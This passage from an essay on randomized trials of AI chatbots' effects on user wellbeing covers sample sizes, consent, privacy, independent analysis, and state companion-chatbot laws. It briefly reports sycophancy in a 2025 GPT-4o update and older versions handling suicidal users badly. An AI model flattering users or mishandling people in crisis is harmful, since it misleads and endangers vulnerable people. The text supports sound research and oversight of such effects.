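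The budget grows quickly when the developer asks about particular groups or rare harms. If a fifth of the people in the trial are vulnerable, about 450 vulnerable people will finish in each group. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.11 SD among them but not to rule out a harm of 0.05 SD, so the developer would have to recruit extra vulnerable people. In the personal advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 6 to 8% of people got clearly worse or crossed a screening threshold for depression or anxiety within three weeks. To detect a rise from 7% to 8%, a trial would need nearly 11,000 people per group. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and detecting a rise to 0.20% would take about 110,000 people per group. Surveys can't realistically reach that many people, so for the rarest harms the developer would have to compare classifier results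 across versions, despite the classifiers' errors.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks in its first year, so the versions compared in a six-month trial would probably be replaced before it ended. The developer could instead randomly assign users to a training choice rather than a fixed model. For example, one group could always get a version of the newest model trained with thumbs-up data, and the other a version trained without it. The trial would then estimate the effect of that choice across several models. The developer would have to build two variants of every release, but the result would be more useful than a precise estimate for a model no longer in use.

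A developer that knows an old version handles suicidal users badly can't ethically keep a holdback group on it for an experiment. It would have to give everyone the safety fixes and hold back only the change under test. People may also get attached to the version they are assigned, as some users did to GPT-4o, so the developer should tell participants from the start when they will lose access to it.

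Many people use several assistants. If participants do half of their chatting on a rival's app, a true difference of 0.10 SD between versions might show up as 0.05, and the trial would need four times as many people to detect it. The developer can ask participants what else they use, but it shouldn't exclude those who switch, since they may have left because of the version they were given. Few users would accept a browser block on other assistants, like the one in the deactivation trial, for six months.

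### Consent and privacy

Companies constantly run A/B tests without asking users. Most people don't mind if the test is about the colour of a button, but they may mind a good deal if a company deliberately gives them a version that might make them lonelier. In 2014 there was an outcry when people learned that Facebook had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds to see whether the mood of their own posts changed. A developer should ask people before including them in a wellbeing trial. It can tell participants that they will get one of two versions without saying which one the researchers expect to do better, because knowing that might influence their answers to questions about their lives.

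A trial that asks for consent includes only people who agree to take part. Random assignment still makes the comparison between A and B fair, but those who agree may be happier or more organized than those who refuse, and the people in most trouble may be the least likely to sign up. The developer can measure part of this difference by comparing participants' hours of use with those of a random sample of users, using totals that identify nobody.

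The surveys would also create a record that links named accounts to depression and loneliness. As a safeguard, a university could hold the answers under codes, and the company could give it each participant's chatbot version and total hours of use, but no conversation text. The company would not see the survey answers, so it could not use someone's loneliness score to personalize their chatbot or sell them a subscription. People might answer more honestly if they knew this.

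### Who runs the trial and who defines wellbeing

A company that designs, runs and reports its own trial can leave out an unfavorable outcome or never publish. An outside team should therefore control the analysis code and have the right to publish whatever the result, under a plan made public in advance. The company would still control which versions people got, so the outside team should also be able to check the assignment records. Allcott and colleagues ran their Facebook and Instagram trial jointly with Meta's researchers, so academics and a company can work together on this scale if the company agrees.

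It is harder to say who should choose the outcome. Andalib Samandari, one of HumaneBench's developers, told Rumage that its principles are "our view on what being humane means", and that other cultures might want something else. Benchmark scores depend on such views. In ImpactBench, for example, assistants lose marks when they recommend one of two job offers to a user who wants help deciding. People would disagree about whether that recommendation intrudes on the user's independence or just answers the question.

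Alternatively, users could set part of the standard. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a brief about systems that recommend posts and videos, proposes designing them around people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations" and suggests asking people directly what they prefer. In the trial, each participant could write down two goals before getting a version, such as learning to code without help or seeing a brother more often, and report their progress six months later. People would choose goals of different difficulty, but random assignment would spread easy and hard goals evenly between the groups.

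Participants' own goals can't replace a common wellbeing scale. A man who wants only to be left alone with his chatbot might achieve his goal and still be doing badly, and someone who never thought about friendship wouldn't list it as a goal. If a trial reports both measures, readers can see where the results differ, and the developer then has to argue openly for one of them. Both measures also leave out people other than the user, such as a brother who gets fewer calls. The trial could also ask participants to nominate a friend or relative to answer a short survey.

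### What companies have to disclose

So far, AI companies have mainly committed to testing how their models behave. OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy after the April 2025 update, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. These commitments do not include running trials like the one described above or publishing measures of users' lives.

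The law requires even less. California's companion chatbot law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts some video game characters, simple voice assistants, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT for work, but they also confide in it and it can remember them, so it arguably falls under the definition. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) says the boundary may not always be clear and advises companies whose products adapt to users over time to assess whether they are covered.

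Covered companies must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals the company made in the previous calendar year, and its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions.

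The public will learn little about wellbeing from these reports. The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, so 10,000 referrals could come from a million people or a hundred million. As with OpenAI's weekly estimates, a rise in referrals wouldn't show that users were doing worse. The reports may contain only the information the law lists, so a company that had measured its users' loneliness could publish the results elsewhere but not in the report.

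The law also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. According to a summary of Wrigley and Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, no method is widely accepted and consistently accurate outside clinics, and language models often miss indirect signs. Wrigley and Hanson also note that inferring someone's mental health from their messages may conflict with privacy laws that restrict collecting sensitive data. A wellbeing trial could face the same conflict, which is another reason to get people's consent and keep their answers from the company.

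Other American states are following California. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The common themes it identifies are telling people they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. None of these involves measuring how users are doing. More laws may come, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year.

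Investigations and lawsuits may force companies to reveal more than reports do. California's law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal research. Rumage reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into how AI companies measure, test and monitor their products' harmful effects on minors.
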